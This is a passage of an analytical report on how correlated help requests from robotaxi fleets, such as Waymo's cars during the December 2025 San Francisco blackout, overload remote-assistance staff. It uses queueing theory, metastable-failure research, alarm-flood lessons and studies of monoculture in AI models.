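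Wuhan was therefore a simultaneous failure, followed by what looks like a surge of calls from people. San Francisco was different. Waymo says its cars there were waiting for answers, although an industry source quoted in HK01 compared the two events and said that Waymo's cars had also stopped under a "minimal risk" rule. Faster answers would have got many of the San Francisco cars moving. They might have reassured passengers in Wuhan, but nothing published suggests that answering a car's question would have restarted it.

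### How a little correlation widens the range

If each of N cars has probability p of asking for help during a given minute, the expected number of requests in that minute is Np, whether or not the cars ask independently. Correlation changes how much the actual number tends to differ from that average.

The usual measure of this spread is the variance, whose square root is the standard deviation. Each car either asks, with probability p, or doesn't, so its variance is p(1 − p). If the cars are independent, their variances add, so the variance for a fleet of N cars is Np(1 − p).

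If the cars are not independent, each pair adds something more. Let r be the correlation between any two cars, which is 0 if they ask independently and 1 if they always ask in the same minutes. Each pair then has a covariance of rp(1 − p). The sum counts every pair twice, once in each order, which makes N(N − 1) terms. Adding these to the independent variance gives:

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

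A fleet of 800 cars would be close to the number of Waymo cars that entered the outage area on 20 December. If each car has a 2% chance of asking for help in any minute, the mean is 16 requests a minute. With r = 0, the variance is 15.7 and the standard deviation is about 4, so a minute with more than 28 requests would be very rare. With r = 0.05, the bracket in the formula is about 41, which raises the variance to 642 and the standard deviation to about 25.

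Even a correlation of 0.05 matters in a fleet, though it would be hard to notice in a study of just two cars. Each pair of cars adds a little to the variance, and the 800 cars make 319,600 pairs.

The number of requests can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 25 around a mean of 16 can't describe a symmetrical spread. The extra variation has to come from occasional very busy minutes. Suppose each car has a 1.7% chance of asking in 99 minutes out of 100, and some common event raises that chance to 33% in the other minute. The average is still 16 requests and the correlation is still about 0.05, but there would be around 13 requests in a normal minute and about 265 in the busy one. Someone who watched the fleet for an hour could easily miss the busy minute and conclude that 20 responders were plenty.

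The bad minutes would also cluster, because a blackout lasts for hours. An operator might get few requests for weeks and then far too many in one evening. The formula covers only a single interval, so it can't be used to predict how long a surge lasts, which strongly affects the backlog.

Growth makes the difference larger. If the fleet doubles to 1,600 cars, the mean doubles to 32. With independent requests, the standard deviation rises only from 4 to 5.6, so the load becomes steadier in proportion to its size, and operators save by sharing a pool of responders. With r = 0.05, the standard deviation also doubles, to about 50, and the saving almost vanishes. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told WIRED in 2022 that "scaling is what kills you", because larger fleets run into problems that did not happen when they were small. Correlated requests are one such problem, and a trial with 20 cars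 would reveal very little about them.

No one outside the companies knows the correlation r for any robotaxi fleet, and it varies with the pair of cars and the kind of event. Two cars on the same street in a blackout may have a high correlation, while a car in San Francisco and one in Phoenix probably have almost none unless a software update or a server failure affects both. An operator with full records could estimate r for each kind of event, but the estimate will be too low if the records include no citywide blackout.

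### Correlated errors in other AI systems

Researchers have studied a similar problem under the name algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model. If every employer in a city screened applicants with one program, an applicant it wrongly marked down would be rejected everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in "Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare" (2021). As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less precise, independent judgements would.

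*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the concern that institutions using the same model will have perfectly correlated errors. Measurements of language models show a correlation that is strong but not perfect. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gave groups of AI agents 50 questions and recorded which ones each agent got wrong. The average correlation of errors between agents running the same model was 0.68, with 0.83 for Mistral and 0.59 for Llama.

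With a correlation of 0.68, ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. That figure is ten divided by 1 + (N − 1)r, the bracketed term in the variance formula. As a result, a market of ten honest agents got 67.6% of the questions right, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but the nine extra agents didn't help much. The agents were also unanimously right or wrong on a question far more often than independent agents would be.

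0.68 would be the wrong value of r for a fleet of cars, because the agents all answered the same questions, whereas cars face different streets. The study also measured errors rather than requests for help. Requests surge when many systems are unsure at the same time. If the systems are all wrong but confident, none of them asks for help, which may well be worse. The result is more useful as evidence that copies of a model behave alike on the same input, even when their answers are somewhat random.

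Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of monoculture a study finds depends on which models and questions it includes, and on what it assumes independent behaviour looks like. Two models may both fail a question because it is hard, and a researcher could reasonably subtract that agreement before calling the rest monoculture. But someone deciding how many responders to employ has to count all of it, because a hundred cars that ask for help at a confusing junction create as much work as a hundred that ask because of a shared flaw.

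### Whether a mix of models would help

If identical copies ask together, an obvious remedy is to make them less alike, which may not make them less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes research on "model multiplicity", which found that many tasks allow a range of equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. The paper itself studies how far models can be trained to be individually accurate but seldom wrong on the same cases.

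Using different software in parts of a fleet would bring only a modest gain. Suppose the 800 cars in the earlier example are split into two groups of 400 with different software, with r still at 0.05 within each group and no correlation between the groups. The standard deviation falls from 25 to about 18. Reducing it to 4 would require a different system in almost every car.

Even that calculation is optimistic for a blackout, because both groups would face the same dark signals. Two systems that each find dark junctions difficult would both ask for help, even if they were built very differently. Systems from different developers may also share a training method. The prediction-market paper attributes the monoculture it describes to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. If that is right, buying models from two companies that both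 use this method might bring less variety than the buyer expects.

Using different models would help most against a faulty update, because the update would affect only the cars that received it. But an operator can get much of the same protection more cheaply by sending each update to a few cars first and watching how often they ask for help. Against a failure like Cruise's, a second server or network would be more useful than a second model, as long as it doesn't depend on the same component as the first.

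A simpler way to add variety would be to give cars different thresholds, so that some ask for help when their confidence falls below 0.95 and others when it falls below 0.90. This would spread out the requests, but it would deliberately make some cars less cautious than others. If 0.90 is safe, there is little reason for the other cars to ask at 0.95, and if it isn't, no car should use it.

Running two complete driving systems would be far more expensive. The operator would have to test both, investigate the failures of both and train responders to understand the questions from each. The operator would also lose one advantage of identical copies. When hundreds of cars send the same question for the same reason, a single well-judged answer might serve them all. This is harder if the cars run different software and report the problem in different ways.

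## How a burst of requests outruns the people answering

A surge of requests creates a backlog when requests arrive faster than responders can answer them. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how long the backlog gets from the arrival rate (requests per minute), the handling time (how long a responder spends on each request) and the number of responders.

### Load and capacity on a normal evening

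Waymo has published how many responders it has but not how often its cars ask for help, so the rates in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose 70 responders take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. They serve a fleet of 3,000 cars, and each car normally runs for 44 minutes between getting one answer and asking the next question. Together the cars send about 67 requests a minute, so utilisation is 67 divided by 140, or about 48%. The load, which is the average number of responders busy at any moment, is the arrival rate multiplied by the handling time, or about 34.

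Requests may have to wait even when responders are idle half the time, because requests bunch together by chance. If a single responder takes 30 seconds over each request and gets one a minute on average, half the requests arrive while the responder is busy. With two responders and twice as many requests, the share that waits falls to a third. With ten responders and ten times as many requests, it is about 4%. Responders are busy half the time in all these cases, but a larger group is more likely to have somebody free.

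### Erlang C

The usual formula for the chance of waiting is Erlang C, named after the Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. Call centres use it to plan their staffing, and Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applied it to the remote operation of vehicles. For a load A and c responders, it can be written in two steps:

B = (A^c / c!) × c / (c − A)

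Chance of waiting = B / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B)

The terms before B in the second line give the relative likelihood of each number of requests in progress, from zero to one fewer than the number of responders. B covers all cases in which every responder is busy. The average wait is the chance of waiting divided by the gap between capacity and the arrival rate.

With a load of 34 and 70 responders, fewer than one request in ten million would have to wait. The picture changes as the load approaches capacity:

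| Utilisation of 70 responders | Requests a minute | Share that wait | Average wait before a responder is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 67 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 90% | 126 | 29% | 1 second |
| 95% | 133 | 57% | 5 seconds |
| 99% | 139 | 90% | 39 seconds |

Raising the load from 90% to 99% of capacity takes only a tenth more requests but makes the average wait about thirty times longer. If the load, A, reaches the number of responders, c, then c − A is zero and the formula no longer gives an answer.

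### Square-root staffing

Planners often use a simpler rule, known as square-root staffing. They take the average load and add a margin proportional to its square root:

Responders needed = A + β√A

The planner chooses β according to how much waiting is acceptable. With β = 2, a load of 34 requires a margin of 12, for a total of 46 responders, and about 3% of requests would wait. If the fleet grew fourfold, the load would rise to about 135 but the margin only to 23. This is why one large pool needs fewer responders than several small ones.

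By this standard, 70 responders look extravagant. A manager who saw only ordinary evenings could reasonably conclude that the company should employ fewer people.

Erlang C and the square-root rule assume that requests arrive independently. When they do, the variance of the load equals its average, A, so the standard deviation is √A and a margin of a few multiples of √A covers nearly all the variation. If requests from different cars are correlated, the variance is much larger and the same margin covers far less of the variation.

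*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a remote support centre that receives requests in batches. When a car is unsure what lies ahead, it sends its current state to the centre. The support system then simulates many possible futures for the car and passes them to a pool of people, so one call for help creates many tasks at once. The same mathematics roughly describes a group of cars that reach dark traffic lights together. In the paper's simplest model, requests in batches of n have (n + 1)/2 times the variance of single requests with the same average load. If the requests in the example came in batches of 20, the standard deviation would rise from about 6 to about 19. With β still at 2, the number of responders needed would rise from 46 to just over 70.

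Daw and colleagues warn that a planner who treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will always hire too few people. They found that doubling the size of every batch exactly doubles the staff needed, but doubling the number of batches does not. They estimate that Los Angeles, where people drive about 2.1 times as many miles as in Minneapolis, would need only 1.8 times as many operators. Their staffing calculations treat batches as arriving independently, but in a blackout the same cars send new requests at the next junction, so one burst follows another.

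*Staffing under Taylor's Law* (Hong, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for services where the variance of arrivals exceeds the average: the margin should grow with the load raised to a power between 1/2 and 1. A power of 1/2 gives the square-root rule, while a power of 1 means that a fleet twice the size needs twice the margin, so pooling no longer saves anything. A fleet with a constant correlation between its cars comes close to the second case.

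*Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* (2020) says that staffing plans based on the square-root rule are typically too optimistic when arrivals vary this much, and that researchers have paid relatively little attention to demand that depends on earlier intervals. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) notes that demand in consecutive periods is often positively correlated in practice, but leaves the problem to future research. A blackout that lasts for hours produces an extreme case of this correlation.

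### An outage in one city

Now suppose a power cut darkens the traffic lights in one city, where 800 of the 3,000 cars are driving. Each of those cars runs for only 4 minutes between requests. The other 2,200 cars carry on as before.

The simplest calculation uses an open model, in which the arrival rate doesn't depend on how many cars are already waiting. The 800 cars send 200 requests a minute and the others send 50. Responders can answer 140 of these 250, so the backlog grows by 110 every minute. After half an hour it contains 3,300 requests, more than the 3,000 cars in the fleet, and it keeps growing until the outage ends.

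This cannot happen if the requests are blocking, because a waiting car sends no new requests and so never has more than one in the backlog. As more cars wait, fewer can send requests, and the arrival rate falls until it matches what the responders can handle. Queueing theorists call this a finite-source model.

Let W be the response time in minutes, from the moment a car asks until it has its answer, including the 30 seconds of handling. A car in the blacked-out city runs for 4 minutes, waits for W minutes and then repeats the cycle, so it asks once every 4 + W minutes. A car elsewhere asks once every 44 + W minutes. The backlog stops growing when the cars ask at the same rate as the 70 responders can answer:

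800/(4 + W) + 2,200/(44 + W) = 140

The solution is W ≈ 4.5 minutes. Cars in the affected city spend slightly more than half their time waiting, so about 420 of the 800 are standing still at any moment. About 200 cars are also waiting in the other cities, compared with about 25 on a normal evening. Most of this backlog builds up within the first ten minutes.

The equation treats requests as a steady flow and leaves out chance variation, which matters little when hundreds of cars are waiting. It also assumes that responders take requests in the order they arrive, can each handle every kind of request, and don't slow down under pressure.

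The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. The response times include handling.

| Situation | Response time in the affected city | Cars waiting there | Cars waiting elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal evening | 0.5 minutes | 9 | 25 |
| Outage, cars run 4 minutes between requests | 4.5 minutes | 420 | 200 |
| Outage, cars run 8 minutes between requests | 0.8 minutes | 73 | 39 |
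| Outage, 140 responders | 0.5 minutes | 89 | 25 |
| Outage, 19 responders for this city and 51 for the rest | 17 minutes | 650 | 25 |

### Why twice the average capacity is not enough

On a normal evening, the 70 responders have about twice the capacity they need. The outage uses up all of that capacity, although nearly three-quarters of the fleet is behaving normally. Only about 360 cars, or 12% of the fleet, would keep every responder busy if each asked for help every 4 minutes. Even if the other 2,200 cars never asked for help, the 800 in the blackout would wait an average of 1.7 minutes per request.

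Average utilisation is therefore a poor guide to how a pool would cope in a surge. That depends on how many cars one event could affect and how often each would request help. In the example, the operator would need about 114 responders just to keep up, and some more to absorb chance variation.

When responders are near capacity, small changes in how often cars request help have a large effect on the delay. If the interval between each car's requests in the affected city falls from 44 minutes to a little over 8, the responders can absorb the extra work, and drivers nearby would notice almost nothing. If the interval then falls from 8 minutes to 4, the response time rises from 0.8 minutes to 4.5. A slight drop in each car's confidence could therefore turn an apparently normal evening into one with hundreds of stationary cars. This may partly explain why Waymo's cars seemed to cope for about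 two hours on 20 December 2025 before the backlog formed.

Handling time matters in the same way. If responders spent 40 seconds on each request instead of 30, the response time during the outage would nearly double, to more than eight and a half minutes.

Asking less often can therefore shorten response times as much as adding many staff. Halving the rate at which the city's cars ask for help brings the response time down to 0.8 minutes. To achieve the same by hiring, the operator would need about 108 responders on duty instead of 70. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) reached a similar conclusion about remote supervisors who watch automated cars merge into traffic. When other automated cars made room, fewer merges needed a supervisor, and this helped more than adding supervisors. Neither calculation counts the risk that a car that asks less often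 will make more mistakes.

### How the delay reaches other cities

A blackout elsewhere can delay a car in Phoenix. In the example, the car's question joins the same queue as those from the junctions without power, so it waits 4.5 minutes instead of half a minute. About 200 cars are waiting in cities without a blackout.

Separate teams would protect those cities but leave the affected city short of responders. If the operator divided its 70 responders in proportion to the cars, the affected city would have 19. Its cars would wait about 17 minutes for each answer, and 650 of the 800 would be standing still. More cars would be waiting in total than with a shared pool, because some responders in the other team would be idle. Sharing is therefore better overall, but it means an operator cannot assess the risk to one city by looking at that city alone.

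Certifying responders for only some types of request, as Waymo does, can unintentionally split a pool. If 35 of the 70 responders could approve crossings at dark junctions and the other 35 took everything else, the wait in the affected city would be about 7.4 minutes, while waits in other cities would barely change.

### Checking the example against real fleets

The invented rate of 67 requests a minute on a normal evening is plausible. According to Waymo, its 3,000 cars drove over four million miles a week in February 2026, so that rate would mean one request for roughly every 6 miles. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites press reports that Cruise's cars in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles, and that 98% of its remote assistance sessions were answered within three seconds.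 The cars in the example request help slightly less often than Cruise's did.

Waymo's cars may well request help even less often. A letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey mentions an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he intervened about 30 times a day, while each responder in the example answers around 460 requests in eight hours. The operator's claim is weak evidence because it is unverified and predates most of the fleet's growth, and he may have counted only the more serious interventions. But if ordinary requests are that rare, Waymo's responders have much more spare capacity than those in the example.

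The outage in the example is also more severe than the real one. It produces about 95 stops a minute in the affected city, most of them longer than two minutes. At that rate, Waymo would have reached its 1,593 stoppage events in 17 minutes, but the company counted them over eleven hours. The real surge must have been milder or much shorter, or only some of the cars' requests were blocking. The example illustrates the mechanism, but it isn't a reliable basis for estimating how long Waymo's cars waited on 20 December.

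### How many vehicles one person can serve

Estimates of how many vehicles one remote worker can handle vary widely, largely because they cover different kinds of work. A Coventry University study described in IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* found that one person can monitor about five vehicles without becoming overwhelmed. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 600 people on duty. Waymo's responders can each serve far more cars because they don't watch cars that haven't requested help.

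Remote driving takes up still more of a person's time. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), one scenario has 125 remote drivers doing the work of 250 truck drivers. Users choose how long a queue they will accept, and the model gives the lowest ratio of remote drivers to trucks that stays within that limit. The ratio could be lower if remote driving started at 8 AM instead of midnight or 5 AM, so it depends on the timetable as well as the size of the fleet.

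Hickert and colleagues studied a task closer to on-call assistance. They simulated traffic at 1,097 motorway merge points in three Californian counties, using data from an ordinary Wednesday in August 2018, and assigned a supervisor to an automated car whenever it might collide with another vehicle while merging. This arrangement needed over 99% fewer supervisors than assigning one to every car. With automated cars making up a quarter of traffic in Los Angeles County, an average of 8 supervisors were busy, but the peak was 32, four times the average.

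To plan for other days, Hickert and colleagues used a formula that assumes requests arrive independently. They found that pooling the three counties reduced the number of people needed, especially when they required very high reliability. Correlated requests would matter most under that same requirement, so the estimated saving is probably too large for events that affect all three counties. The formula also assumes that a car proceeds unsupervised if nobody is free, so it cannot produce a backlog. They leave days with unusual demand to future work.

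Goodall is unusual in asking what happens if every vehicle needs help at once. He assumed that all American driving was automated, that a vehicle needed help once every 397 hours, and that each case took five minutes. Then 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, and if an emergency lockdown left them all in need of a remote driver, the national workforce could not serve that one city. The scenario is extreme because each vehicle would need an operator for an entire drive rather than briefly. Goodall also compares only the number of operators with the number of vehicles and does not model how a queue would develop.

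In *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations Centers*, a 2025 report for the non-profit research organisation MITRE, Rudin, Lettie and colleagues conclude that no single ratio of operators to vehicles suits every company. A shared queue lets fewer people support a larger fleet than assigning each operator to particular vehicles does, but it gives them less oversight of each vehicle. One method they describe for finding the right ratio is to give each operator more vehicles until failures appear, and then to stay near that limit.

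This method could be dangerous if the tests cover only ordinary conditions. The 70 responders in the example could support about 6,000 cars on normal evenings before waits became noticeable. If the operator let the fleet grow that far and the same 800 cars were then caught in a blackout, the response time would be over 12 minutes. Rudin and colleagues say that tests should cover the full range of operating conditions, and a citywide outage ought to be one of them.

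They also recommend floating staff, who train for several roles and move to whichever team is busiest. They suggest that an operator with such staff may not need to change its ratios when demand rises. That seems right for moderate increases, but in the example, 44 extra people would have to start within a few minutes just to stop the backlog from growing.

Responders who could handle several cars at once would also add capacity. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compared ways for a remote operator to guide automated vehicles past road works, calls simultaneous requests an "ever-present likelihood" in fleet management. Its data suggest that one person can handle several requests at once, within limits. If Waymo's responders could handle two at a time without slowing down, the queue in the example would disappear. But the people in the study were alert and rested, and responders several hours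 into a blackout may not be. The study also leaves open how long a vehicle can safely go without attention.

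## How waiting spreads disruption and worsens the answers

The queueing example assumed that waiting doesn't change how often cars ask for help. On a real street it probably does. A car that is stopped at a junction for five minutes gets in the way of other cars, some of which may then need help, and people nearby start phoning about it. A long queue may also make the answers worse, because responders who hurry are more likely to make mistakes.

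### Stopped cars that stop other cars

Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that images from the San Francisco blackout show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, a problem he has also encountered himself. Waymo acknowledged in a statement on 23 December that slow responses to its waiting cars had in some cases contributed to congestion on "already-overwhelmed streets", but did not say by how much.

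It's reasonable to infer that congestion then makes cars send new requests, since a jammed junction is harder for software to interpret than an empty one. Drivers go out of turn, pedestrians walk between the cars, and a stopped van can hide the cross traffic. Waymo has said that some of its 1,593 stops may have been due to congestion or erratic drivers, which fits this inference. But it hasn't published how many requests came from jams and how many from dark traffic lights.

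The strength of this loop depends on how many further requests each request causes. Call this number k. If 100 cars ask for help because of the blackout, their stops cause another 100k requests, those cause 100k², and so on. As long as k is below 1, the total is:

Total requests = 100 / (1 − k)

With k = 0.2 the loop adds 25 requests to the original 100, which an operator might not notice. With k = 0.5 it doubles the total, and with k = 0.8 it multiplies it by five. If k reaches 1, the requests keep growing until nearly every car in the area is waiting.

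Nobody has measured k for a robotaxi fleet, and it would vary with how long cars wait for answers. A car that gets its answer in five seconds blocks almost nobody, while one that waits ten minutes may block a whole street. So k rises when the responders fall behind.

When robotaxis block each other, helping them in the wrong order also wastes some of the responders' work. An answer to the third car in a line achieves nothing until the first one moves. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have created "spiraling delays", worse than a shortage of responders would cause by itself. He also raises the possibility that the cars rejected every suggestion from responders, who could then have spent several minutes on one car without freeing it.

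### The other queues

A stopped car also creates work for people outside the remote assistance team. In the city's records, people reported 32 of the 42 incidents on 20 December by calling 311 and seven by calling 911. Fire department leaders and Muni operators reported three each. The total exceeds 42, presumably because some incidents were reported in more than one way.

Dispatchers had to answer every call about the same car, so they handled more calls than there were incidents. SFMTA suggests that repeated calls may reflect how long an incident lasted, which makes sense because the longer a car stands in the road, the more people come across it. City staff also phoned Waymo's hotline repeatedly, including twice about the car that delayed the ambulance.

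Firefighters can lose time in several stages when a robotaxi is in their way. According to SFMTA, they may first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they try to reach the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If its representative can't move the car remotely, the company may release control so a firefighter can drive it. This procedure occupies both a firefighter and someone at the company, probably for much longer than a routine confirmation does.

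Waymo's responders also do longer jobs than approving a crossing. After one of its cars hit a student in Santa Monica, a responder in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. A few jobs like that would take several people away from the queue during a surge. Waymo hasn't said whether this happened on 20 December.

When remote help fails, someone else has to go to the car. Blasting News (2026) describes a Waymo car that, even with remote assistance, couldn't get through traffic slowed by a fire on a motorway in Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. The account is second-hand and gives few details. In a blackout, retrieval crews must also drive through congestion the stopped cars have made worse.

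The evidence for San Francisco is much better for some of these links than for others:

| Link | Evidence from 20 December |
|---|---|
| Slow answers add to congestion | Documented, since Waymo said so |
| Stopped robotaxis block other robotaxis | Documented in images, but nobody has published a count |
| Congestion makes cars send new requests | Inferred |
| Stopped cars lead to calls to 311 and 911 | Documented in city records |
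| Stopped cars lead to calls to Waymo's hotline | Documented in city records |
| A surge of requests from cars slows the hotline | Waymo's explanation at the March hearing, without staffing figures |
| Passengers in stopped cars overload rider support | Inferred |
| Congestion delays the crews sent to retrieve cars | Inferred |

The evidence mostly shows how stopped cars affect people. There is weaker evidence that this disruption then leads to more requests from cars or leaves fewer responders free. The strongest is Waymo's statement that the surge in requests slowed its hotline, which would suggest that the request and hotline queues shared staff or managers.

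### Overloads that outlast their cause

Computer engineers call an overload that keeps itself going a "metastable failure". Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), which drew on years of running large computer systems. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a broken server, first overloads the system. The overload then creates extra work, which keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone.

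*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Some background interference cuts its capacity to 600. Requests now take too long, so the programs that sent them give up and send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so the service stays overloaded even though the underlying demand is only 700.

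How much spare capacity would prevent this depends on how far an overload can multiply the work. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, a service always recovers once the trigger has gone if:

Normal load < normal capacity / (w_L × w_C)

Here w_L is the largest factor by which the overload can increase the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which it can reduce capacity. If a program may retry a request twice, each request can produce up to three attempts, so w_L is 3. The service is then safe if its normal load is below a third of its capacity. If the overload can also halve the capacity, the limit falls to a sixth. If retries are unlimited, w_L has no upper bound, so no load is safe.

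Huang and colleagues say that a service above that limit may still recover if engineers remove the trigger before the loop overwhelms it. Operators accept the risk because keeping enough idle capacity to stay below the limit is expensive. In the paper's example, a database can handle 300 requests a second, but a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests before they reach it, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

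Waymo's remote assistance may have a similar weakness. The company says its software settles the vast majority of requests before a responder answers. If that share were normally 90%, and a blackout produced only questions the software couldn't settle, responders would have ten times as much work even if the cars sent no more requests than usual, which could create a large queue. Waymo hasn't given a percentage, so the 90% comes from the database example, and nobody outside the company knows whether this happened on 20 December.

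Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 cases that looked metastable, and added one from inside Twitter. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were metastable failures. Repeated requests sustained over half of the cases. Of those with a reported duration, the largest group lasted between four and ten hours. In more than half of the cases, engineers recovered by shedding load, for example by refusing some requests. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to judge which failures qualified.

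The Twitter case is more relevant to people answering questions because it didn't depend on repeated requests. As the queue grew, it took up more memory, and the software spent more time clearing out memory it no longer needed. This slowed the useful work, so the queue grew further. The failure began while engineers were running a peak load test on a busy day. They reduced the load three times, but the success rate stayed below its target for many minutes, until the service restarted.

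Brooker (2021) praises Bronson and colleagues' paper on metastable failure but thinks it overstates the idea's novelty, because control engineers, operations researchers and people who work in health care already knew of similar problems. This makes it more plausible that the idea applies outside computing, but doesn't show that it applies to robotaxis.

### Cars that don't ask twice

Robotaxis appear to lack retries, the most common ingredient of a metastable failure. A car with a blocking request stops and waits, and nothing Waymo has published suggests that it sends the same question again. Without retries, the backlog can't grow as it can when thousands of programs resend their requests to a slow server.

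In the previous section's example, about 620 cars were waiting at the height of the outage, 420 of them in the city without power. If the lights come back and every moving car returns to asking for help once every 44 minutes, the moving cars send about 54 requests a minute. The responders can answer 140 a minute, so the backlog clears in about eight minutes.

For the backlog to stay at 620, the remaining congestion would have to cause each moving car in the city to send a request every 4 minutes, as often as during the blackout. This seems unlikely once the traffic lights are working, unless the streets are so jammed that cars can't act on the answers they receive. The calculation also assumes that responders work at their usual speed. If each request took them 80 seconds instead of 30, they could answer only about 53 a minute, slightly fewer than the moving cars send, and the backlog would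 not clear.

An overload among robotaxis more plausibly sustains itself through slower work than through repeated requests. A responder may need longer to understand a junction full of stopped cars than an empty one, and may have to try several suggestions. Calls from police and passengers could take up more of the team's time, and responders may tire as the evening goes on. In Huang and colleagues' terms, each of these either raises the cost of a request or lowers capacity.

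Events in San Francisco can't show whether an overload there became self-sustaining, because the trigger never went away during the period that matters. Many traffic lights were still dark when the city's reports of trouble peaked, so the peak could have come from the continuing outage even though Waymo had already suspended its service. SFMTA notes that outages and stops also continued on later days. To show a metastable failure, Waymo would need to publish the size of its backlog before and after the power came back in a particular district.

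The hotline is a closer match. Unlike a car, a dispatcher who gets no help can hang up and call again, and several dispatchers can call about different cars at once. Each repeated call takes up a line or a staff member, so the next caller waits longer. But the match is incomplete, because a dispatcher who stays on hold, as one did for most of a 53-minute call, is not placing new calls.

Operators can try to predict when a service would become vulnerable without waiting for another blackout. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) do this by combining queueing models, simulations and simplified copies of the service. A robotaxi company could do something similar with its own records of requests, handling times and traffic, though it would have to guess how people would behave in a surge larger than any it has seen.

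### Alarm floods in process plants

There appear to be no public figures on whether Waymo's responders make more mistakes when they are busy. Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. One disturbance can set off many alarms within minutes, and control-room operators have to work out what is wrong while the alarms continue. Engineers call this an alarm flood.

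The best-known example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a severe electrical storm disturbed several of the refinery's units that morning. Operators should have shut down the catalytic cracking unit but kept it running. A control valve there was closed, although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into a vessel that it could leave only through the pressure relief system, which could not handle the flow. About five hours after the disturbance began, a pipe failed and released 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded.

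In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, according to HSE's full investigation report of 1997. That is one every 2.4 seconds. If they divided the alarms equally, each had less than five seconds to recognise an alarm, decide what it meant and act. HSE lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several failures, along with poor maintenance, an unassessed modification to the plant, and screens that gave no overview of the process. The alarms made it harder for the operators to find the fault that caused the explosion.

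The industry's benchmarks are far lower. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on international standards, gives these targets:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per operator console in ten minutes, normal running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes, during an upset | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

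The target for normal running allows about ten minutes per alarm because the operator has to assess the situation, correct it and see the process respond. A flood begins when the rate goes above ten alarms in ten minutes and ends only when the rate falls below five. At Milford Haven, each operator's share in the final minutes equalled about 125 alarms in ten minutes, more than twelve times the target for an upset.

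Many plants have struggled to meet these limits even without an emergency. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that meeting them may require cutting the number of alarms by an order of magnitude. Most of the guidance therefore covers removing unnecessary alarms, such as those that repeatedly switch on and off, rather than training operators to work faster.

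The limits themselves don't apply to robotaxis. An alarm may take ten minutes to handle and a confirmation only seconds, and the IChemE Safety Centre says other industries need to calibrate the numbers for their own work. Waymo's system also assigns each request to one free responder, while the Milford Haven operators faced all their alarms at once. During a flood of requests, responders don't see most of them because they are still in the queue. Responders may still feel pressure to hurry, especially if they can see how many cars are waiting, but Waymo hasn't described what their screens show about the backlog.

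Two of the lessons seem to apply anyway. First, operators at Milford Haven lacked an overview. A responder looking at one car's cameras likewise sees one dark junction, and may not realise that several hundred other cars are in the same position or that the car behind is another robotaxi. Second, the IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators who receive too many unhelpful alarms stop believing them and ignore them. A responder who has approved fifty safe crossings in a row could similarly approve the next one without looking properly.

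### How speed and rarity affect accuracy

Experiments in other fields support the concern about haste. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, asked five radiologists to read abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The rate of major misses rose from 10% to 26.6%. This was a small pilot study, and reading a scan is much harder than checking most junctions, but the result suggests that experienced people can't double their speed without making more mistakes.

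Rare problems are also easy to miss even without a time limit. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and stop searching sooner.

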